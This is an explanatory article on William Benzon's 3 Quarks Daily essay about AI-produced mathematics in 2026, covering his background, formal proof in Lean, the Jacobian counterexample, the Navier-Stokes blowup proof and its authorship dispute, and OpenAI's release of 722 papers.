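# William Benzon's essay "The AI Mathocalypse is a gift": its argument, the results behind it and the replies

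## The essay, its author and the ideas needed to read it

"The AI Mathocalypse is a gift" is an essay by William Benzon, an American independent scholar who trained in literature and computational linguistics. The online magazine 3 Quarks Daily published it on 2 December 2026. "Mathocalypse" is a name for the wave of mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026. Benzon wrote after three events in particular: a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow on 8 September, OpenAI's release of 722 papers on 6 October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The results and mathematicians' reactions to them unsettled Benzon, who is not a mathematician himself.

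Benzon argues that the results are a gift, and that people will absorb them only slowly and with difficulty. Absorbing a proof means understanding it well enough to explain its ideas and use them elsewhere, which takes much more than knowing that it is correct. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the other. A mathematician could agree that absorption will take decades and conclude that the results are a burden on the profession. An engineer might happily use a true theorem that nobody understands, in which case the slowness would hardly matter. Anyone who holds both claims, as Benzon does, needs a reason to think the understanding is worth the work.

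Benzon begins with remarks by the Fields medalists Ngô Bảo Châu and Terence Tao, then gives a history of proof. He contrasts chess with natural language (the kind people speak, as opposed to programming languages), describes mathematics as a mixture of the two, and then discusses the ability of language to refer to itself. His career explains much of this unusual approach.

### William Benzon

Benzon was an undergraduate and then a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University. On his blog, New Savanna (2025), he names the literary scholar Richard Macksey as his mentor there and credits another teacher, Earl Wasserman, with introducing him to the close reading of poetry, particularly Coleridge's "Kubla Khan". He wrote his master's thesis on the poem. He had found a formal pattern in it that "smelled like computation", as he wrote in New Savanna's *Courtesies and Seams* (2018), and nothing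 in literary criticism helped him understand what the pattern was about.

In 1973 Benzon moved to the State University of New York at Buffalo, still working on "Kubla Khan", as he recalled in another post on New Savanna (2014). A fellow student introduced him to David Hays, the founding chairman of Buffalo's linguistics department. Hays had worked on machine translation from Russian at the RAND Corporation and had coined the term "computational linguistics". He tutored Benzon once a week at Benzon's kitchen table, where they had room to draw diagrams.

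The diagrams were semantic networks. Benzon (2011) explains that the meaning of a word lies in its relations with other words, so a theorist can draw meaning as a web of labelled links. When Benzon asked how long the system would take to learn, Hays told him two to three months. Benzon privately thought he would be faster, but it took him three. He spent the time learning to go back and forth between ordinary sentences and the diagrams underneath them. "It WAS math, albeit of an informal kind," he wrote in New Savanna of those sessions, and the only way to learn it was to work the problems. That experience gives him first-hand grounds for expecting that absorbing a large body of mathematics will be slow.

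Hays also edited *The American Journal of Computational Linguistics* and gave Benzon a paid job as its bibliographer. Hays wanted "informative" abstracts, which stated an article's main result. A reader in a hurry who trusted the journal could read the abstract and skip the article.

After his degree, Benzon taught at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, failed to get tenure, and went on working with Hays. They published together on natural intelligence and the evolution of cognition. Benzon acknowledged that Hays had mathematical skills he lacked, but said he was better at certain kinds of qualitative analysis and knew music and literature. They collaborated until about the time Hays died in 1995. According to *Bill Benzon*, a biography in the electronic literature database ELMCIP, Benzon was also a senior scientist at the company MetaLogics and wrote a book on music and the mind, *Beethoven's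 Anvil* (2001). He has also performed on the side as a jazz trumpeter and has shared a stage with Dizzy Gillespie.

Benzon's interest in language that refers to itself goes back to his work with Hays. People learn what many words mean from the physical world. Benzon (2024) suggests that the remaining words can get their meaning from patterns of other words, which may include formal symbols from mathematics or chemistry. He calls this "metalingual definition", the use of language to define language, and refers readers to two papers he wrote with Hays.

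S. Abbas Raza, an engineer and philosopher by training, founded 3 Quarks Daily in 2004. The site links to good writing on science, literature, politics and philosophy, a range that suits Benzon, and publishes original essays by its editors and guest columnists. Benzon wrote for it well before the mathocalypse, including a memoir of Macksey in 2019 and an essay comparing chess and language as problems for AI in February 2026. He also works out ideas on New Savanna, where he introduced the February essay in *Chess, Language, and AI @3QD* (2026) and admitted that it had stopped short of the argument he was aiming for. The same post includes a line from his conversation the night before with Claude, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot, so he was already a regular user of the technology when the autumn's results came out.

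Claude is a large language model, an AI system that learns from a very large body of text and produces text, including mathematics and computer code. Around 2000, the mathematician Timothy Gowers imagined a conversation between a mathematician and a computer two or three decades later. The computer was a well-informed helper but had no clever ideas. By the autumn of 2026, large language models were far more capable than the computer he had imagined.

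### Conjecture, proof and formal proof

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that nobody has proved or disproved. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of the prime numbers, was a conjecture from 1859 until November 2026.

Mathematicians can settle a conjecture by finding a counterexample, a single case that shows a general statement to be false. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers can never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 two mathematicians used a computer to find a counterexample to this claim, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone can check with a calculator.

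Showing that a general statement is true takes a proof, because the statement usually covers infinitely many cases and no list of examples will exhaust them. A proof is an argument that leads from things mathematicians already accept to the new statement by steps that leave no room for an exception. How small do the steps have to be? David Hilbert gave the strictest answer about a hundred years ago. Stepan Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, sets out his definition. A proof is a sequence of formal statements

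$$A_1, A_2, \ldots, A_n$$

in which every statement $A_i$ satisfies one of two conditions. Either it belongs to a fixed set of axioms, or the sequence already contains both some statement $A_j$ and the statement $A_j \Rightarrow A_i$ ("if $A_j$, then $A_i$"). A statement is provable if some such sequence ends with it.

Suppose the list already contains "*n* is even" and "if *n* is even, then *n* + 2 is even". The rule then allows "*n* + 2 is even" as a new line. Checking this step requires no insight, only comparing strings of symbols, so a machine can do it as well as a person. A formal proof is a proof written in this style, in a fixed symbolic language with no step left out.

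Mathematicians adopted Hilbert's definition as the official account of what they do but continued to write in ordinary prose. Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who has ever submitted an article that strictly follows Hilbert's system. He calls the picture of mathematics as completely objective truth, independent of any community's consensus, a "convenient lie". A published proof is usually a sketch, detailed enough to convince experts that they could fill in the rest. For most of the past century, the assurance that a proof was correct therefore depended on experts reading it, which is hard to sustain when machines write proofs faster than people can read them.

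### Lean and a small example

Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which mathematicians and AI systems write formal proofs. Asterisk's *automating math* explains that Lean and similar programs, such as Coq and Isabelle, check that a proof's conclusions follow from its assumptions. Lean began as a research project under the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), it is now looked after by an organisation with five years of philanthropic funding, which will then become a nonprofit foundation like those behind Linux and the programming language Rust.

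For example, the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so two even numbers can be written as *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Then *m* + *n* = 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which is even because it is twice the whole number *a* + *b*.

Here is the same argument in Lean:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
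    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  refine ⟨a + b, ?_⟩
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines state the theorem. `Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `∃ a, m = 2 * a` means "there is a number *a* such that *m* = 2*a*". The assumptions that *m* and *n* are even are labelled `hm` and `hn`. The goal, which comes after them, is to show that there is a *c* with *m* + *n* = 2*c*. The proof starts at `by`. The two `obtain` lines use the assumptions to get numbers *a* and *b* with *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*. The `refine` line gives *a* + *b* as the required *c*, which leaves one equation to prove, *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*). The last line substitutes 2*a* for *m* and 2*b* for *n*, then multiplies out the bracket using `Nat.mul_add`, a rule from Lean's library. Both sides are now 2*a* + 2*b*, so Lean closes the goal.

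If someone tried to prove in the same way that the sum of two odd numbers is odd, no choice of *c* would satisfy the final equation, and Lean would report an error. A small core program in Lean, called the kernel, makes the final decision on whether a proof is valid. In *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskrecki writes that a proof assistant gives an absolute guarantee, provided its kernel is sound, while a chatbot's proof in ordinary prose gives none.

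The guarantee has two limits that matter once proofs get long. The first is Lean's `sorry` command, which closes any goal. People use it as a placeholder for unwritten parts of a proof, and overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction for beginners, calls it a lie. Lean flags it, so a reader can find out whether a finished proof still depends on it. The second limit is harder to catch. Lean's kernel checks the proof of the statement it receives, but a person has to check that the statement is the intended one. If every 2 in the example were changed to a 3, Lean would still accept the file, but the theorem would be about multiples of three while its name would still refer to even numbers.

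### Knowing that and knowing why

The swap from 2 to 3 also shows that the proof uses nothing special about the number 2. It works for multiples of any number *k*, because it needs only that *ka* + *kb* = *k*(*a* + *b*). A reader who sees this knows why the theorem is true and can use the idea elsewhere.

Lean will also accept a version that offers the reader much less. A remainder of 0 after division by 2 is another way to express evenness, and in that form the proof shrinks to one word:

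```lean
theorem even_add_even' (m n : Nat)
    (hm : m % 2 = 0) (hn : n % 2 = 0) : (m + n) % 2 = 0 := by
  omega
```

`omega` is an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic. It works out the steps and the kernel checks them. The theorem is as certain as before, but someone who had only this file would know that the sum is even without knowing why. The file doesn't help with the general case either. If you replace the 2 with an unspecified *k*, `omega` fails because it handles division only by particular numbers, while the longer proof still works. Readers of Benzon's old abstracts were in a similar position, since they had the result on good authority but had not seen the argument.

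Two proofs can be equally complete and open to inspection but differ in how well they explain the result. In slides called *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura shows an AI system proving that twice the sum of the numbers from 0 to *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1). He states the theorem with a `sorry` where the proof should be, and the AI replaces it with a working proof and explains its strategy in English. The proof uses induction, showing that the formula holds for 0 and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Every step is clear, yet many people finish it without feeling that they know where *n*(*n* + 1) came from. The older explanation is to write the numbers 1 to *n* in a row, then again backwards underneath, and add up the columns. There are *n* columns and each adds up to *n* + 1, so the total is *n*(*n* + 1).

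Anyone can work out why theorems this small are true in a minute or two. Experts may need years to do the same for a theorem with a long machine-written proof, and some may decide that the certificate is enough. Nesterov notes that people accepted something similar in software a while ago. Anybody can train a neural network to tell cats from dogs, but nobody can look at its matrices and explain which curves or contrasts distinguish the two.

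A mathematician can also understand why a theorem is true without having a written proof. David Bessis opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with an epigraph from the geometer Bill Thurston, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." He then describes his own best theorem, which he never wrote up. It came together one morning in Lausanne while he was preparing his last invited conference talk, and the proof felt obvious to him. He only had time to add a remark to the final slide. He had already left academia for a startup and knew he would be too busy to write up the proof, so his audience had to take his word for it.

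## May to September 2026: from a checkable counterexample to the Navier-Stokes proof

Bessis understood a theorem that he never wrote up. With the AI results of 2026, a finished proof or counterexample usually came first, and mathematicians then had to work out why it worked. Benzon expects that work to be slow. The results of May to September mostly support him, though those that were easy to check were not always easy to understand.

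### The unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture

In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) includes the result in a fast-growing list of resolved problems. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat sheet. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. Erdős knew of other grids that give slightly more, and some 80 years ago he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs should stay below *n* to that power once *n* is large enough.

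The conjecture is about what happens as *n* grows, so no single drawing can refute it. A disproof has to give arrangements for infinitely many values of *n* and show that they all beat some fixed exponent, so checking one means reading a proof.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture needs much less. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and announced it on 19 July. The conjecture, which goes back to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, is about when you can recover the inputs of a polynomial map from its outputs. Such a map takes a list of numbers and produces another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Calculus gives a local test. You arrange the map's partial derivatives in a square table and take its determinant, a number that measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. If this Jacobian determinant isn't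 zero, no two points very close to that point have the same output.

The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a global inverse, not just local ones, and that inverse is also a polynomial map. This is true with one variable, because a polynomial whose derivative is a non-zero constant has the form *ax* + *b*, and you undo it by subtracting *b* and dividing by *a*.

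In Alpöge's counterexample the determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different points go to the same place. Three polynomials in three variables are enough for this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
Q &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
R &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}
$$

These are the three points:

| *x* | *y* | *z* | *P* | *Q* | *R* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
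| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3/2 | 13/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3/2 | 13/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Take the middle row. There *xy* = −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2. Substituting gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
P &= -\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac94\cdot\tfrac14 = -\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14\\
Q &= -\tfrac32 + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0\\
R &= 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0
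\end{aligned}
$$

The determinant takes longer. At the origin only the terms *z* in *P*, *y* in *Q* and 2*x* in *R* matter, and they give

$$
\det\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&1&0\\2&0&0\end{pmatrix} = -2.
$$

At a general point the nine derivatives are messier, but anyone who multiplies them out, by hand or with a computer algebra program, will find that everything cancels except −2. The conjecture is therefore false for three variables, and also for any larger number, since you can add extra variables and leave them unchanged. The map does not settle the case of two variables.

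Symmetry explains part of this. Changing the signs of *x* and *y* leaves the product *xy* unchanged, so *P* stays the same, while *Q* and *R* change sign. Where *Q* and *R* are both zero, changing their signs has no effect, so the second and third points in the table had to map to the same point. The symmetry doesn't explain why the determinant is always −2, which is the surprising part.

Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, made much the same complaint, telling Roytburg that one can check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who works on Lean, was more excited. Lean had confirmed the counterexample by the time he woke up on Monday. For Buzzard, understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" well enough to regenerate the result from the idea. By that standard, a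 reader can verify this counterexample in an afternoon without understanding it.

### The August result on the zeros of the zeta function

In August Anthropic published a paper by an unreleased version of Claude about the Riemann zeta function. The zeros of this function, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the nontrivial zeros lie on one line, where the real part of the input is exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of them lie there, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. It tried 650 ideas that failed and passed the vetting to 60 subordinate agents, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself over many steps. The human staff mostly encouraged Claude.

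James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medallist, told the magazine that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". He saw no way to get from the result to the Riemann hypothesis itself, which was settled in November. Even showing that 100 per cent of the zeros lie on the critical line would not have proved the hypothesis, because a few stray zeros among infinitely many would not change the percentage. Maynard also praised Anthropic for crediting earlier work.

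Outsiders can't check the August theorem by substitution, as they can the Jacobian counterexample, but an expert could say within days that it contained an idea. How quickly people understand a result seems to depend on whether it connects to methods they already know and whether somebody has written it up for them. The next result, a 166-page proof released by OpenAI, had neither advantage. Seven weeks earlier, in July, Buzzard had thought AI was not yet capable of a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text.

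### The Navier-Stokes equations and the four versions of the problem

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

$$
\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,
$$

where *u* is the velocity at each place and time. The left side of the first equation is acceleration and the right side is force per unit of mass.

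| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| ∂*u*/∂*t* | how fast the velocity changes at a fixed place |
| (*u*·∇)*u* | the change a moving bit of fluid feels because it travels to places with a different velocity |
| −∇*p* | the push from high pressure towards low pressure |
| *ν*Δ*u* | friction between neighbouring parts of the fluid, which evens out differences in velocity; *ν* is the viscosity |
| *f* | an external force, such as gravity or a propeller |
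| ∇·*u* = 0 | the fluid doesn't compress, so as much flows into any small region as flows out |

The second term makes the equations hard. It contains the velocity twice, so doubling the speed quadruples it but only doubles the friction term. If the fluid keeps concentrating its motion into smaller regions, its speed might become infinite in a finite time, which is called a singularity, or blowup. The question is whether friction always prevents this.

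In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered its prize for a proof of any one of four statements:

| Version | Where the fluid is | External force | Statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | all of three-dimensional space | none | every smooth start leads to motion that stays smooth forever |
| B | a pattern that repeats in every direction | none | the same |
| C | all of three-dimensional space | smooth | some smooth start and force have no solution that stays smooth forever |
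| D | a pattern that repeats in every direction | smooth | the same |

"Smooth" means the quantity has no jumps or corners, and neither do its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on without end. The solutions must also have finite energy (in the repeating case, within each cell of the pattern).

On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. The theorem, as *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates it, holds for every viscosity above zero. There is a smooth force, acting only within a bounded region and for a limited time, and a flow that starts from rest and stays smooth until time 1, with

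$$
\sup_{0\le t<1}\|u(t)\|_{L^2}<\infty, \qquad \limsup_{t\uparrow 1}\|u(t)\|_{L^\infty}=\infty.
$$

The first expression bounds the energy, and the second means that the fluid's maximum speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. Because the flow stays inside a bounded region, it can be shrunk to fit inside one cell and copied into every cell, which gives version D with little extra work.

The external force is the controversial part of the problem's wording. Version A covers only fluids without an external force, so it isn't the opposite of version C, and after 8 September it was still possible that every unforced fluid behaves well. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released a proof of blowup without any force, together with a Lean formalisation. Tao (2026) recorded the result the same day in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced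 Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Version A is therefore false. Tao doesn't discuss the repeating case, so version B may still be open.

Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, writes that the result does not affect practical uses of the equations, such as aircraft design and weather forecasting. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast.

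### A vortex that spirals inward and stretches

OpenAI describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward and speeds up as it gets longer and thinner, "like spaghetti". Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University, have since rewritten the proof in two parts. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) is about the vortex.

Their description uses a length *λ* that shrinks to zero as the singularity approaches. In the middle of the vortex it is the square root of the time left. There is also a fixed number *δ*, positive but less than 1/200. Ignoring constants, the vortex has

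- width *λ*
- length *λ*^(1−*δ*)
- speed *λ*^(−1−*δ*).

The speed goes to infinity as *λ* goes to zero. The energy doesn't, and one line of arithmetic shows why. Energy is roughly speed squared times volume, and volume is width squared times length:

$$
\lambda^{-2-2\delta}\cdot\lambda^{2}\cdot\lambda^{1-\delta} = \lambda^{1-3\delta},
$$

which shrinks to zero. The fluid moves faster and faster, but there is less and less of it moving at that speed. The stretching is extremely gentle by comparison. Length divided by width is *λ*^(−*δ*), so when the time left falls by a factor of a million, *λ* falls by a factor of a thousand and the ratio rises by less than 4 per cent.

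This vortex does not quite satisfy the equations. In a ring around its core, the acceleration does not match the combined effect of pressure and friction. The difference could be defined as the external force *f*, but that force would go to infinity along with the speed, and the theorem would show only that an infinite force produces an infinite speed. The Clay Institute rules this out by requiring *f* to be smooth.

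Adding small, rapidly oscillating motions to the ring gets around the problem. Lei and Ren (2026) call these motions pulses in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*. A pulse has roughly the form *a* cos(*Nφ*), where *a* is the amplitude and *N* is a large frequency. The cosine averages to zero over a full cycle, so the pulse adds almost nothing to the average velocity. But the equations also contain products of velocities, and the square of the cosine averages to 1/2, so the pulses carry momentum across the ring in proportion to *a*². With the right amplitudes, that momentum makes up for what the vortex lacks.

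Because *a*² can't be negative, pulses can push momentum only in certain directions, which together form a cone. The missing momentum has to point inside that cone, and much of the first part of the proof consists of shaping the vortex so that it does. The pulses also have to stay localized. The vortex's shear, the difference in speed between neighbouring layers, first makes each pulse grow, and then friction damps it out, so each one lasts briefly and stays in a small region.

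Each correction leaves a smaller error that needs its own correction, until the remaining error shrinks faster than any power of *λ*. This remainder is the external force, and it stays smooth through the moment of blowup.

Before OpenAI's work, Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years on the idea of building a singularity by adding ever finer oscillations. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, explains their strategy with an abstract equation *N*(*u*) = *f*, where *N* stands for the law of motion (not the frequency above), *u* for the flow and *f* for the force. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa start with a tame flow and add a small, high-frequency correction that makes the flow more singular near the blowup time but hardly changes the force. They then do the same to the new flow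 at a much higher frequency, and repeat. If the additions to the force shrink fast enough, the force stays smooth while the flow blows up.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had obtained the singularity this way, but their force was not smooth, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story.

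### How OpenAI's agents found the proof

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. They divided the agents into groups, within which agents could talk to each other, search a stored copy of the internet and run code. For Navier-Stokes, separate groups received versions A and B of the problem, where a proof would show that the equations are well behaved, and versions C and D, where a proof would show that they aren't.

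The researchers also included some problems they considered easier, such as the Euler problem, which asks the same question for a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a blowup with no external force. OpenAI's staff had not expected this. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier-Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. They used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the work.

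The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It produced a proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, needed another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. The Navier-Stokes work took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens (the chunks of text that a language model produces). A person reading at normal speed without a break would need roughly seven centuries to read that much text.

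Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) used OpenAI's public prices to estimate it at six to ten million dollars, several times the Clay prize, which OpenAI said it does not intend to claim.

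### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

The rumour that prompted OpenAI to act concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster. They had been working on singularities in fluids with Claude and Codex for almost a year and had a breakthrough on 15 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which did not solve a Millennium problem. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the pair had meant to spend more time making the argument readable.

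They released the Euler proof and two related ones just before midnight on 7 September because they had learned that OpenAI knew of their progress. Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof about 12 hours later.

The two sides agree that OpenAI began work only after hearing the rumour. OpenAI also recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force, but claims Navier-Stokes and the unforced Euler result for itself. What happened in the authorship negotiations is less clear. OpenAI says it approached the pair after completing its own proof, believing that they had solved Navier-Stokes too, and offered a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. Buckmaster told NPR that the company would have included him as an author on its paper if he had dropped Alpöge. According to Willison,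 OpenAI was willing to wait for Buckmaster to publish or to have him write a paper about its result, but ruled out Alpöge as a co-author because he works for a competitor.

The more serious accusation concerns the pair's drafts, all of which they had put into Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions or given it access to them. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked again about training. He told NPR that there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about the pair's approach than the company admitted.

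Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this at a press briefing: "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes him and adds that the Navier-Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Bubeck's denial covers what OpenAI typed into the model, but Buckmaster had asked what the model was trained on. In a written statement, OpenAI said that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem, but that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

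The mathematics gives OpenAI some support. Lei and Ren compare the constructions and find that Alpöge and Buckmaster amplify ever finer layers, using the flow built so far to amplify each one, as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa do. OpenAI's proof starts from a collapsing vortex and uses pulses to supply the missing momentum. A model that had simply copied the pair's drafts would probably have produced something closer to them. The comparison can't rule out a subtler influence through training, and nobody outside OpenAI can check. Axios raised the wider question of whether researchers can trust the labs' tools with unpublished work.

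Mathematical institutions responded within days. In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), dated 10 September, the European Mathematical Society celebrated the result as "a milestone in the history of mathematics". But it stressed that the solution follows a strategy closely related to one by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, and worried that mathematicians outside OpenAI had no access to the model. The next day 25 Fields medallists, including Maynard, published a harsher statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. On 21 September OpenAI set up an independent advisory group on mathematics, which includes the Fields medallist Martin Hairer. The group is meant to help review and explain new results, but has no say over how fast OpenAI pursues them.

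### What specialists learned from the proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and expressed hope for "waves of new human understanding". Eleven days later, NPR asked specialists and found almost no such understanding. Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any from the proof. He had spotted a new idea in Claude's August paper, so he had no general objection to machine-written mathematics.

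Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who works with AI himself, said that readers can't tell from the manuscript which parts are important and which are routine, or how the idea could be used on other problems. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing", but that for now "the paper doesn't teach us much." Buckmaster, who was hardly a neutral judge, called it terribly written, but said that his own rushed papers weren't very well written either. Few of the mathematicians doubted that the theorem was true.

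Benzon writes about this gap, and on the eve of OpenAI's announcement Tao had explained why it matters. Solving such problems, he wrote, "is only a proxy goal" for developing understanding and insight. In his view, solving even Navier-Stokes without that understanding would be much less significant than the popular media suggest.

The Lean check doesn't close the gap and may not cover the written argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (October 2026), the mathematician Anders Hansen argues that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the one in prose. When an AI system translates an argument into Lean, it has to resolve ambiguities in the text, and it can end up proving the theorem by a different argument. The theorem would still be proved, provided the statement in Lean is the intended one. But someone studying the 166 pages to learn why the theorem holds could not rely on the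 Lean check to confirm each step.

By then, people who could vouch for the steps had begun reading the proof. Lei and Ren posted the first part of their account in September and the second in November. They claim no original mathematics and say they aim to give a readable version of OpenAI's proof. They devised a new linear model that explains the core of the vortex more clearly, and they simplified the repeated corrections by working out the pressure once per round, where OpenAI's version recalculates it in between. Such changes require knowing what each step is for. The two parts are written for specialists and together run to more than 280 pages, against OpenAI's 166. If this is typical, mathematicians will have to write explanations longer than a machine's proof in order to absorb it.

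Others have started to use the construction elsewhere. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), Peter Constantin, Mihaela Ignatova and Vlad Vicol proved that a class of nearly symmetric flows like OpenAI's vortex stays regular if the force is analytic in space. An analytic function's values in any small region determine it everywhere, so unlike a merely smooth function, it can't be zero in one region and nonzero in another. A vortex of that type therefore needs a force that is smooth but not analytic, which nobody could have learned from the announcement. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* makes a more modest connection by rewriting a solution from 1998 in the coordinates of OpenAI's vortex.

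So the verdict of late September no longer holds for specialists in fluid equations, who can now explain how the singularity works and have begun to find its limits. It took them about two months to get a complete, readable account. Buckmaster's larger hope, a new toolkit for complicated flows that might improve models of turbulence, has not yet been realized.

The unforced proof of 20 November may be easier to follow. Tao found its general strategy clear straight away because it follows one of the routes that experts expected. Alpöge and Buckmaster numerically build an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao still thought that it needed more work to become a professionally written proof. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that, a day later, the numerical calculation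 at the centre of the 79-page paper had not yet been released. Readers could therefore follow the plan but could not yet retrace the computation.

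## October 2026: 722 papers at once and the word "mathocalypse"

Specialists in fluid equations were four weeks into their work on the Navier-Stokes proof when OpenAI released 722 more papers, on 6 October.

### What OpenAI released

The papers came from the internal model that had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Mathematicians had some warning, since OpenAI had disclosed on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

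On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The Navier-Stokes proof had taken a group of about 10,000 agents.

OpenAI sorted the 722 papers into 372 groups, so Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, is too generous in crediting each paper with solving a famous open problem. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group stands for one problem, the model solved roughly one in eleven.

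The papers cover number theory, algebraic geometry, group theory, topology, probability and theoretical computer science. About 45 per cent came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), although the code does not always prove the paper's main theorem. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

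The result that most astonished number theorists is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Proofs and Prompts' collection of mathematicians' first responses, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought it "complete science fiction". Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that for a human "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked."

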